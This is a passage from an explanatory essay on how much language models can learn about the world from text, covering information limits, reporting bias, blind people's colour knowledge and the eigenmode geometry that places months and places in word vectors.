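The mathematics is sound, but the summary of a record is a rather special case. "Losses got worse" is a single sentence that leaves out the figures behind it, whereas a language model learns from very many descriptions of the same world, some of which are tables of figures. The inequality implies that there is a limit to what the model can know, but not how high that limit is.

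In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) estimated how well anyone could recover what a speaker meant from the words of a single utterance alone. They split the remaining uncertainty into a part that knowing the situation would resolve and a part that nothing would resolve. One test used 904,996 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers may drop a pronoun when the listener can supply it, and they did so in about a fifth of these lines. Cheng and Cotterell calculated that no method could name the intended pronoun from the line alone in more than about 93% of cases. A crude rule that reads off the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right in 85% of cases. Predictors trained on the vectors of six language models did little better.

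The other test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. "Darkish red" may be enough to pick the right one, but it covers many shades. For one fairly generous margin of error, the ceiling on recovering the colour from its description was 70%, and all six models fell below it. Three of them had learned from images as well as text, but this couldn't help them exceed the ceiling because the test gave them only the words.

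Both tests isolate an utterance from its context. In a novel or a transcript, the preceding text often shows whom a dropped pronoun refers to, so the ceilings for whole documents are presumably higher.

### Very long chains

Some of what people write has already passed through several other people, and a model may learn from text that other models wrote, so the chain can have many more than two links. If the errors are uncorrelated, ten links with a correlation of 0.8 each leave an overall correlation of about 0.11.

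John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes what happens in long chains of this kind with his Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. If each stage depends on earlier stages only through the one just before it, information about the start can't increase along the chain. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach some fixed amount. Far enough down the chain, each stage passes on nearly all the information it still has about the start.

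The surviving information need not be simple, and no stage has to preserve it exactly. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, an otherwise sympathetic commentary, makes both points in response to how people sometimes read the theorem. The theorem doesn't restrict how complex the surviving information can be, and it also holds for a chain that loses nothing. Information can also survive imperfect links. If successive links have correlations of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, approaching 1, with uncorrelated errors, the end-to-end correlation stays above one half however long the chain grows.

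Wentworth's later post *Abstractions as Redundant Information* describes the information that survives as whatever is present in many places at once. Any part of a gear shows how far the gear has turned, but the rattling of one bit of metal reveals nothing about a distant bit. Text has this kind of redundancy when many people describe the same place independently. Unlike whispered messages, text can also be copied exactly. A latitude of 39.5 is likely to last longer than "a few hours up the road", and it can pass through a thousand websites unchanged, in which case the Xerox principle very nearly holds.

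### Information and geometry

The data processing inequality limits how much a model can know about where cities are. It does not limit how closely the model's geometry resembles a map, because the same information can come in almost any arrangement. Suppose a publisher replaces each city's latitude with a code number:

| City | Rank from south to north | Code |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 1 | 3 |
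| Reno | 2 | 1 |
| Toronto | 3 | 4 |
| Portland | 4 | 2 |

Every city has its own code, so the codes carry all the information in the ranking. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states more generally that reversible transformations don't change mutual information. But the scrambling destroys the geometry of the ranking, since the correlation between rank and code is exactly zero and cities next to each other in the ranking never have neighbouring codes.

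Now suppose a reader works out the code and writes the cities down in their true order. The reader's list has a correlation of 1 with the ranking, even though the codes have a correlation of zero with both the ranking and the list. The codes screen off the ranking from the list, but the correlations don't multiply because the links aren't linear. The parts of the ranking and the list that a linear fit on the codes leaves unexplained are perfectly correlated.

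A model's geometry can therefore match the world better than the raw text does, even though training added no information about the world. A list of the distances between a hundred towns doesn't look like a map, but anyone with a ruler and compass can draw one from it. The distances don't determine which way is north or whether the map is a mirror image.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, showed that a network can make information easier or harder for a linear classifier to use without losing any of it. They first trained a linear classifier, which uses pixels much as a linear probe uses a model's activations, to identify handwritten digits from the top halves of their pictures. It was right about 85% of the time. The researchers then passed the pictures through reversible networks, which could not lose information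 whatever their weights. Training one such network made the digits easier for a linear classifier to identify than they were from the pixels. When they trained another to make the task as hard as possible, accuracy fell well below 85%.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that depends on who is using it, and show that computation can create it. The R² of a linear probe is one example, since it measures what a linear predictor can use. This R² can rise between text and model without violating the data processing inequality, which assumes a user with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make a similar point with AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. By the usual measures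 it gained almost no information, because everything it learned follows from the rules and a short training procedure. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021) shows that for noisy responses, such as those of neurons, the geometry and the noise together determine the mutual information. But many geometries can carry the same information, so a good map in a model's vectors doesn't show that the model had a source besides text.

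### When text screens off the world

Screening off is close to true by construction for a model that learns from text alone. Its weights depend on the training text, random numbers and the developers' design choices, and the last two presumably have nothing to do with where Reno is. So given the whole text, Reno's actual position makes no further difference to the model's vectors.

As Cheng and Cotterell note, the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. Many also learn from images, and a photograph of a coastline contains details that nobody has written down. Some use tools. A model that queries a thermometer gets a reading that no person had to describe, although one that searches the web mostly gets more text. Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Each choice carries at most one bit, so a million choices carry at most 125 kilobytes, which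 is very little compared with trillions of words. Even so, a rater who has lived in Reno may correct a mistake that most writers make.

Users can also paste the records themselves into a model's prompt. Vandeventer and colleagues accept that this works for small problems, but argue that a large business's records won't fit and that the model still interprets records using knowledge it learned from descriptions.

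When a model also receives information about the world by routes other than text, the text no longer limits how much information about the world the model can hold. As with Alice's three categories, the data processing inequality holds again if the middle stage includes everything the model receives, including images, readings and ratings. The limit then depends on all of these inputs together.

A linear probe is trained on true coordinates, so information about the world can also reach a researcher's results through the probe itself. Testing the probe on places left out of its training helps, but a left-out suburb of Toronto still has neighbours whose coordinates were used in training. Leaving out whole regions is a stricter test.

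## What human descriptions keep and lose of the world's structure

A model trained only on text can learn no more about the world than the text contains. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how much geography ordinary newspapers contain. They used 50 of the largest American cities and samples of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from the mid-1990s, each three to five million words long. For each newspaper, they counted how often every word occurred in every paragraph, then compressed the counts into a vector of 300 numbers per word, a method called latent semantic analysis. Two cities get similar vectors if they appear in paragraphs with similar words, even when no paragraph mentions both. A program then placed the cities on a flat surface so that those with similar vectors were close together. Unlike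 a linear probe, this program never receives the true coordinates, so any geography in the layout comes from the newspapers.

The layouts matched the real map only loosely, with correlations of 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Fine detail was poor. None of the 50 words most similar to "Seattle" was among those most similar to "Portland", although the two cities are only about 230 km apart.

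News stories often open with the name of a city and its state, and Louwerse and Zwaan worried that shared state names might explain the result. So they also counted how often the names of two cities appear within a few words of each other in a trillion words of web text. The correlation with the map was 0.32, about the same as before, though this method used some 250,000 times as much text.

These correlations depend on the method as well as the text. *Grounding the ungrounded* (2014) found that other ways of counting co-occurrences gave better estimates of where places are. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that standard methods can rebuild a map only if the text mentions the cities together, but that another type of model can do it regardless of how often the names co-occur. So 0.53 is better read as a minimum for what the newspapers contain. Gatti and colleagues (2022) point out in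 *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that the layouts also lack an orientation, like any map drawn from distances alone. A few sentences containing "north of" would be enough to fix the orientation, but this method doesn't use the meaning of sentences.

### Colour without sight

Colour is a harder test for text than geography, because blind people have no other sense to check it with. Roger Shepard, who introduced second-order isomorphism, and Lynn Cooper asked six people born blind to judge how similar the colours in each pair were from their names alone. Their judgements formed two rough clusters, warm and cool colours, with almost no trace of the colour circle that sighted people's judgements produce.

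Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, repeated the experiment with 16 students born blind, 16 who had lost their sight later and 16 who could see. Each student ranked all 36 pairs of nine colour names from most to least similar. This time the group born blind produced a circle, running from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. It differed from the sighted group's circle only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

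The students born blind agreed with each other much less than the sighted students did. The group's circle accounted for more than half the variation in every sighted student's rankings, but it did so for only 7 of the 16 students born blind, and for one of the others it accounted for just 8%. Marmor did find individuals whose own rankings gave a good circle, so pooling alone did not produce it. When Marmor asked the blind students how they had learned about colours, they mostly mentioned chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and advice on how to dress. Ten said they had not thought of the rainbow or a colour wheel, and as a group they produced a circle just as good as that of the students who had.

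van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, looked for the source of such knowledge in text. They used ratings that 12 people born blind and 20 sighted people had given to nine colours on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and clean to dirty. From word vectors they calculated where each colour falls on each scale: subtracting the vector for "cold" from the vector for "hot" gives a direction, and the vector for "blue" points more or less along it. With vectors trained on fiction, a difference of one standard deviation in this measure predicted a difference of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. The weaker result for blind people may seem odd if language is their only source, but their ratings also varied more from person to person.

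Van Paridon and colleagues then deleted sentences from the fiction and trained new vectors. Deleting every sentence that contained both a colour and one of the adjectives hardly changed how well the vectors predicted people's ratings. They also asked students to name things that fit a colour and an adjective together, such as something red and fast, and deleted every sentence containing any of the 242 most common answers. The vectors then predicted the ratings much less well. So colours and adjectives seem to be linked mostly through the things that both describe.

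Some of this structure comes from language rather than the world. English has the phrase "green with jealousy", so a blind person who rates green as a jealous colour has learned something about English. Similarity between colours is a better test, because how similar colours look to people has been measured fairly well. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared vectors for colour words with a colour space based on human perception. Even vectors made from simple co-occurrence counts matched it to some degree, and warm colours matched better than cool ones.

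A reader can also work out things that no text states. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects, such as a book of fairy tales or an instruction manual, are likely to have. Blind people's answers correlated at 0.59, on average, with those of a sighted comparison group, while other sighted people's correlated at 0.72. Blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose, for example that colours in a children's book catch a child's attention. A version of GPT-4 trained only on text reached about 0.5. Counting how often writers mention an object's colours would therefore underestimate what a reader can learn about those colours from text.

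### Few words for many shades

Some loss is unavoidable because a language has far fewer words than there are differences to describe. English has eleven basic colour terms, according to the review *Do we feel colours?*, but people can distinguish many more colours. Naming is therefore a mapping that merges items, like the earlier one from cities to time zones.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, asked whether languages merge colours well. Speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialized societies, and of American English, had named the same 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues treat naming as a game in which a speaker has a shade in mind, says a word, and a listener guesses the shade. If M is the shade the speaker means, W the word and Y the colour itself, an efficient vocabulary minimizes

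I(M; W) − β I(W; Y)

The first term is the vocabulary's complexity, the number of bits a word carries about the exact shade the speaker means. The second is its accuracy, the number of bits a word gives the listener about the colour. The number β sets how much weight accuracy gets. If β is 1 or less, the best vocabulary has a single word for everything. As β rises, the categories keep splitting, and in the limit every chip has its own word.

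For each language, they found the value of β that brought it closest to the theoretical optimum. The average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measures complexity by counting words. The optimal categories also looked much like the real ones. The method is slightly circular because they used the naming data to estimate how often people need to mention each colour, but they tested the theory on languages left out of that estimate.

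An efficient vocabulary still loses a lot of information. If all 330 chips are equally likely, picking one out takes about 8.4 bits, and one of eleven words can supply at most 3.5. The listener is left with around 30 candidates, but they are similar colours. A word for both scarlet and navy would lose as many bits as "red" does and be much less useful. Grouping neighbouring colours preserves their coarse arrangement and limits any error within a category to the width of that category.

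Writers can also describe a shade with several words or compare it to wet slate. Disagreement between them adds information. If seven people in ten call a chip blue and the rest call it green, the proportion gives more information about the shade than any one answer does. In the middle of a category, where everyone says "blue", there is no disagreement to learn from. Category boundaries also differ between languages. Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2023) studied speakers of Tsimane', a language of Bolivia. People who spoke only Tsimane' used two words interchangeably for green and blue, while those who had also learned Spanish used one word for green and the other for blue. A learner with text in many languages could sharpen its categories in much the same way.

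### What people don't bother to write

People also leave out what their readers already know and mention what is unusual or newsworthy, which researchers call *reporting bias*. For example, people breathe all day but hardly ever write about it, while newspapers report murders. Gordon and Van Durme measured this bias in 2013 by counting short sequences of words, and found it especially relevant to text from the internet.

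*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) compared the colours mentioned in text with the true colours of three groups of objects: those with one typical colour, those with a few, and those that can be any colour. Writers mentioned colour least often for objects with one typical colour. They have little need to mention a banana's colour unless it is green or brown, but calling a car red distinguishes it from other cars. The mix of colours in text also matched the true mix less well for single-coloured objects on every measure except the simplest, which was whether the colour mentioned most often is the right one. Text therefore seems to distort the proportions of colours more than it hides an object's typical colour.

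This may help explain a gap in blind people's knowledge of animal colors. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argue in a reply that sighted people's language is "not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors." Few people have reason to write that a crow is black. Hauptman and colleagues note that most blind people do know that school buses are yellow, which they must have learned from other people.

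Reporting bias affects cities too. In the newspaper samples, the number of times a city is mentioned correlates fairly well with its population (0.85, 0.84 and 0.61). But Atlanta and Virginia Beach had almost the same population, and the *New York Times* sample mentions Atlanta, which hosted the 1996 Olympics, 927 times and Virginia Beach twice. Two mentions give little information about where a city is, and Louwerse and Zwaan found that the cities with the fewest mentions were generally placed least accurately in the layouts.

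### Errors that people share

Merging and omission leave gaps in a description, but what remains can still be true, whereas distorted beliefs put false relations into text. The people in San Diego who pointed northeast to Reno held one such belief, and Louwerse and Zwaan list others. People misjudge whether Windsor, Ontario, is north of Detroit (it is to the south, though most of Canada is to the north). They also place European cities too far south compared with American cities at similar latitudes.

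Psychologists disagree about whether the error comes from the tidying-up that Tversky describes or from inferring a city's position from its region's. The dispute matters for text because inference from regions could produce the error even when every sentence is true. "Reno, Nevada" is correct, and so is "Nevada is east of California". A reader who has seen thousands of such sentences but nothing more exact about Reno would sensibly but wrongly guess that it lies east of San Diego, even if no writer believed it.

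Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the 50 cities on a blank sheet. Averaged over the students, the positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, well above the correlations for the newspapers. The students' average population estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the census but at 0.67 to 0.69 with the number of mentions in each newspaper. The average estimate for Las Vegas was 1.5 million, nearly six times the census figure. Some students may have been thinking of whole metropolitan areas, which the census figures exclude. Still, even after averaging, the students' estimates evidently depart from the census in partly the same direction as the newspapers' mentions, perhaps because both follow how famous a city is.

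### What more writers can correct

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, describe language as the compressed output of many minds over many generations. They point out that hardly anyone could invent number words alone, but everyone who learns a language that has them gets them ready-made. A model trained on enough text learns, in their phrase, "the world through human eyes". Because that text comes from many people, one person's mistake need not matter much, provided others make different ones.

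A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose N people each estimate how far east a city lies, and a reader takes the average. Let v be the variance of each person's error, taken over many cities, and let c be the correlation between any two people's errors. The sum of the N errors contains N variances of size v and N(N − 1) covariances of size cv. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

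cv + (1 − c)v/N

The second term shrinks as more people join in, but the first does not depend on N at all. With a typical individual error of 100 km, the typical error of the average, in km, is:

| People | c = 0 | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 32 | 33 | 44 | 74 |
| 100 | 10 | 14 | 33 | 71 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 32 | 71 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 | 32 | 71 |

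Even a correlation of 0.1 between people's errors leaves about 32 km of error, however many people one adds after the first thousand. An unlimited crowd is then only as accurate as ten people whose errors are independent. In general, if the correlation is c, the crowd is as accurate as 1/c people with independent errors.

On questions with two possible answers, following the majority can be less reliable than trusting one person. If four people in five are wrong, as Tversky's students were about Santiago, a reader will be right 20% of the time by trusting one person, but only about 1% of the time by following the majority of eleven.

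The lowest possible error depends on who the writers are. If they form three equal groups, with errors that correlate at 0.1 within a group and not at all between groups, the limit falls from 32 km to 18 km. The newspapers give some reason to expect such groups. The layout from the *Los Angeles Times* was the least accurate for western cities, but it was more accurate than the layouts from the two New York papers further east. Louwerse and Zwaan compare this with an earlier finding that Texans misplace Mexican cities more than Albertans do. (Their own students fit the pattern less clearly, since they also made large errors about the West, far from Memphis.) Mixing sources from different regions should even out some of these errors. Copying reduces the number of independent writers, so a thousand websites that repeat one sentence count as one writer.

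A reader also doesn't have to weight every source equally. One who can tell a gazetteer from a travel blog can give the gazetteer nearly all the weight, whereas the 32 km limit applies to a crowd working from memory.

In a large body of text, slips, typing errors and private misconceptions therefore cancel out. More text also fills many gaps. If one writer in a thousand mentions that crows are black, a million writers mention it a thousand times. But a larger sample from writers with the same habits has the same proportions, so green bananas stay overrepresented. It also passes on any error that most writers make in the same direction, unless the text includes a better source and the reader knows to prefer it.

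The usual tests can't easily show whether models inherit these shared errors, because they score a model by its agreement with people. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* found that ratings from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, correlate strongly with people's ratings of how well colours go with concepts. A model that had copied a human mistake would also score well on such a test. Inherited errors are easier to detect where most people are wrong and there is a fact to check against, as with Rome and Philadelphia, where the models that Fulman and colleagues tested failed.

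*Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias toward efficient compression* (2025) tests for a shared tendency in another way. It repeats two experiments on people with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. In one, the models name colours in English. The other simulates how a language passes between generations, with each learner picking up colour names from the last, so that any preference the learners have builds up along the chain. The paper concludes that the models, like people, lean towards efficient categories. Such a shared tendency is fairly harmless for merging, though not for distances, because a model that merges only the shades that writers have already merged loses nothing further.

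## How training turns text statistics into model geometry

The second mapping in the chain takes words to vectors. For static word vectors, researchers can now calculate its result from co-occurrence statistics without training anything. The standard way to learn such vectors, word2vec, dates from 2013. It works through a text and increases the inner product of two words' vectors when the words occur near each other, while reducing it for words paired at random. (To get an inner product, multiply the matching entries of two vectors and add up the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.)

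Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, simplified this procedure slightly and worked out where it ends up. Let Pᵢ be the probability that a word picked at random from the text is word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words is i and j. If words fell at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The *normalized co-occurrence matrix* is a table of departures from chance, with one entry for each pair of words:

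Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

A pair that occurs together as often as expected by chance gets 0. A pair that occurs together twice as often gets 0.67, and a pair that never occurs together gets −2, the lowest possible value.

Linguists had long used the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ instead, which is nearly equal to M when two words occur together moderately more or less often than chance (0.69 at twice the chance rate). But the logarithm has no lower limit, so pairs that rarely occur together dominate any fit to it. Vectors made by compressing M solved 66.3% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", and word2vec's own vectors solved 68.0%, while vectors made by compressing the logarithms solved 8.4%.

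### Keeping the largest modes

Compression is unavoidable because there are many more words than dimensions. In this test, each of 10,000 words had a vector of 200 numbers. To see what the vectors keep, one can split the table into *eigenmodes*. Each mode is a pattern that gives every word a score, and its *eigenvalue* measures how much the pattern contributes to the table. If φₖ(i) is word i's score in mode k and λₖ is the eigenvalue, then

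Mᵢⱼ = λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + …

Karkada and colleagues proved that the best vectors with d numbers per word keep the d modes with the largest eigenvalues. Word i's coordinate along mode k is √λₖ φₖ(i). Training may rotate all the vectors together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. Training that starts from very small random vectors learns the modes roughly one at a time, largest first, so stopping early has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. On Wikipedia, the first three modes corresponded to biography, government and geography.

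### Four seasons on a circle

A small invented case shows how modes become geometry. Suppose the entries for the names of the seasons are:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Neighbouring seasons occur together more often than opposite ones, and nothing matters except how far apart two seasons are. The table has four modes:

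| Mode | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |

If you multiply each entry in a season's row of the first table by the corresponding score in a mode and add the products, you get that season's score times the mode's eigenvalue. For spring and mode 2, the sum is 0.71 − 0.1 × 0.71 = 0.9 × 0.71, where 0.9 is the eigenvalue.

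Mode 1 gives every season the same score, so it doesn't separate them. Modes 2 and 3 put spring at (0.67, 0), summer at (0, 0.67), autumn at (−0.67, 0) and winter at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in calendar order.

The points lie on a circle because modes 2 and 3 have the same eigenvalue. With unequal eigenvalues, they would lie on an ellipse. The table's symmetry makes the eigenvalues equal, since moving every season one place along leaves the table unchanged but turns mode 2 into mode 3.

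The circle ranks ahead of mode 4 only if words for nearby times occur together more often than words for distant times. Symmetry alone isn't enough. If opposite seasons had an entry of 0.4 and neighbours 0.1, the table would be just as symmetric, but mode 4 would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the circle only 0.6, so the vectors would mainly separate spring and autumn from summer and winter.

### Months, years and maps

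Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, applied this reasoning to real text. They assume that for words such as months, years or places,

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ × C(distance between i and j)

where C is some function of the separation in time or space. They call this property *translation symmetry*, because it means that shifting both words by the same amount changes nothing: January and February occur together about as much as November and December do, once one allows for how common each word is.

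The circle follows for any number of evenly spaced words that wrap around. Number the months m = 0 to 11 and write c(s) for the table entry of two months that are s apart. Take the wave cos(2πkm/12), which goes up and down k times a year, and multiply the table by it. The result for month m is

Σₛ c(s) cos(2πk(m + s)/12) = [Σₛ c(s) cos(2πks/12)] × cos(2πkm/12)

Expanding the left side produces sine terms, which cancel because c(s) equals c(−s). So the wave is a mode with the bracket as its eigenvalue, and the matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. If co-occurrence falls smoothly with separation, the once-a-year pair has the largest eigenvalue after the constant mode and produces the circle. The twice-a-year pair comes next and bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers call a "Pringle". *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports the same ripple in the third component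 of a small network's vectors for the months.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked how well the assumption holds for months in 17 million words of Wikipedia. When they replaced each table entry with the average for its separation, the averages accounted for 87% of the variation. The eigenvalues within each pair of modes weren't exactly equal either, at 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Even so, the median step from one month to the next around the first circle was 31°, close to the ideal 30°.

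Years form a different shape because they don't wrap around (1700 is not next to 2020). Karkada and colleagues solved the case in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with separation, as it roughly does in Wikipedia. The modes are still waves, but they no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. The first mode broadly rises from the earliest years to the latest, and the second separates the middle years from both ends. Plotted against each other, they give an open curve shaped roughly like a horseshoe. Wikipedia has much more text about the years of the two world wars than about neighbouring years. This breaks the symmetry in the text, and the vectors reproduce the break as kinks in the curve.

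Places vary in two dimensions and are rarely evenly spaced, so the same team used a computer to calculate the modes for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading modes vary slowly across the map, and those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia look similar. On an idealized square grid, the vectors reproduce the centre accurately but distort the edges.

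The theory also applies to items other than places and times. Storan and colleagues extended it to other symmetries and tested it on 371 Bach chorales, treating chords as words. Two chords occur near each other about as often when both are moved up by the same interval, so the theory predicts that the chords form the circle of fifths, a diagram musicians use to show which keys are closely related. The predicted and actual vectors pointed in almost the same directions.

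### What is lost with the smaller modes

Even with every mode kept, distances between vectors are not proportional to distances in time. In the seasons example, opposite seasons are twice as far apart in the calendar as neighbouring seasons, but their vectors are only about 1.2 times as far apart (1.34 versus 1.10).

Dropping mode 4 shortens the distance between neighbours to 0.95 but does not change the distance between opposites, a distortion of about 0.15 relative to the full vectors. Dropping mode 3 as well is much worse, because the only remaining mode that separates the seasons, mode 2, gives summer and winter the same score, so the mapping merges them.

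Two words can also share a vector, no matter how many dimensions there are. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves this for a model in which writers choose a topic and then words that suit it. If two words appear in the same proportions across topics, they get identical vectors, even when one is a hundred times as common. Two small towns that people mention only in connection with skiing could therefore get the same vector.

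With longer lists of words, the modes that go first are the short waves, which distinguish close neighbours. Karkada and colleagues calculated what this does to a linear probe that reads a coordinate from the largest r modes. Their result covers evenly spaced items that wrap around. The waves are all a probe has to work with, so the best it can do is approximate the coordinate by adding up the waves that remain. For a very large number of items, their proof implies the following scores:

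| Shortest wave kept | Best R² | Modes needed on a line | Modes needed on a map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole span | 0.61 | 2 | 4 |
| Half the span | 0.76 | 4 | 12 |
| A fifth | 0.89 | 10 | 80 |
| A tenth | 0.94 | 20 | 316 |

The squared error falls roughly as 1/r on a line, where r is the number of modes, but only as 1/√r on a map, because most of the added waves run diagonally and don't reduce the error in either latitude or longitude. Halving the error on a map therefore takes about four times as many modes.

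These figures are rather pessimistic when applied to years. On a circle, such as the months, the coordinate jumps from its highest value (December) back to its lowest (January), and smooth waves reproduce a jump badly. Years lie on an open line, so their coordinate has no such jump. If excess co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7 over half the span of years, the first mode alone gives an R² of about 0.95.

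Either way, a probe can score well on vectors that contain little fine detail. This could explain why Gurnee and Tegmark found a much lower score within New York City than for the world as a whole, but so could a shortage of text about individual street corners.

Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes to 60 of the years and evaluated them on the others. The error on those 60 years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 modes, the probe could reproduce the fitted years exactly but did worst on the others. A penalty on large weights removed this problem.

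Categories similarly lose their finest distinctions first. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in a tree of concepts tend to occur together more often. For a regular tree with two branches at every fork, they prove that the leading modes separate the broadest branches first. In their example, an early mode separates animals from plants, the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and only later modes separate daisies from poppies. A model with too few dimensions for the later modes would therefore represent a daisy as a plant but not distinguish it from other flowers.

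Words can lose most of their nearest neighbours when their vectors are reduced to fewer dimensions. *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation* (2026) cut three kinds of static word vectors to their 32 leading dimensions. On average, words kept 26%, 28% or 48% of their nearest neighbours, depending on the kind of vector. Words in crowded regions kept more than isolated ones.

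But more dimensions don't always help. Small modes contain fine detail but also noise from limited counts. In a 2025 paper, Karkada and colleagues found that adding dimensions makes directions such as the one from present to past tense clearer at first, then noisier. Vectors with few dimensions matched the map of US states better than vectors with many.

### Deleting every pair of months

Word vectors can arrange the months in a circle even without data on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often pairs of words occur together in English Wikipedia, covering the 25,000 most common words. They set every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for words that occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and made 1,000-dimensional vectors from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of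 their vectors closely matched the deleted entries.

This happens because the use of many other words also varies with the season. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A compressed copy of the edited table keeps mainly the patterns that many words share, whereas an exact copy would also contain the zeros. Altering 144 of the 625 million entries hardly changes those shared patterns.

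The seasons example shows how this works. Set all sixteen entries in the seasons table to 0, and suppose that each season also has some helper words with the same statistics as its name had before the deletion. Keeping the three largest modes of the enlarged table gives a circle again:

| Helper words per season | Size of the circle compared with the original |
|---|---|
| 0 | No circle |
| 1 | 67% |
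| 10 | 92% |
| 100 | 99% |

In the real data, ten seasonal words were enough to put the twelve months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The team had picked the seasonal words by how their vectors lined up with the calendar, so their success is a little less surprising. Using more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but more slowly.

The same redundancy probably explains why van Paridon and colleagues could delete the sentences linking colours to adjectives with so little effect.

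Karkada and colleagues also give a model of where the symmetry comes from. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. Suppose too that the time of year screens off "ski" from "December", and likewise for every other pair of words. Averaging over the year then gives

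Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K is the average of g(t − tᵢ) g(t − tⱼ). This is translation symmetry, and here it follows from the season instead of being an assumption. The leading eigenvalues also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting a fixed number of entries therefore matters less and less as the vocabulary grows.

Real text breaks the screening-off condition all the time, since "Christmas" and "Eve" go together whatever the month. A fuller version of the model, in which words also differ in features such as gender, still produces the circle. Geography presumably survives in the same way, through the vocabulary that nearby places share. (Whether a model that has picked up this pattern thereby represents the season, or only the words that go with it, is a separate question.)

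### Frequency and ambiguity

In practice, a word's frequency affects where it ends up, although the table divides out how common each word is and so should remove the effect. The clearest example is "may". In the Wikipedia sample that Storan and colleagues used, it occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as any other month, mostly as a verb. Suppose the month May occurs near "June" at twice the chance rate, and the verb at exactly the chance rate. If one use in six is the month, the word as a whole occurs near "June" at only 1.17 times the chance rate, and its entry in the table falls from 0.67 to 0.15, which makes May look only weakly related to its neighbouring months.

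Storan and colleagues counted "may" as a month only where it appeared next to a number or another month. This left 3,129 uses, similar to the counts for the other months, and raised the average match between predicted and actual vectors from 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

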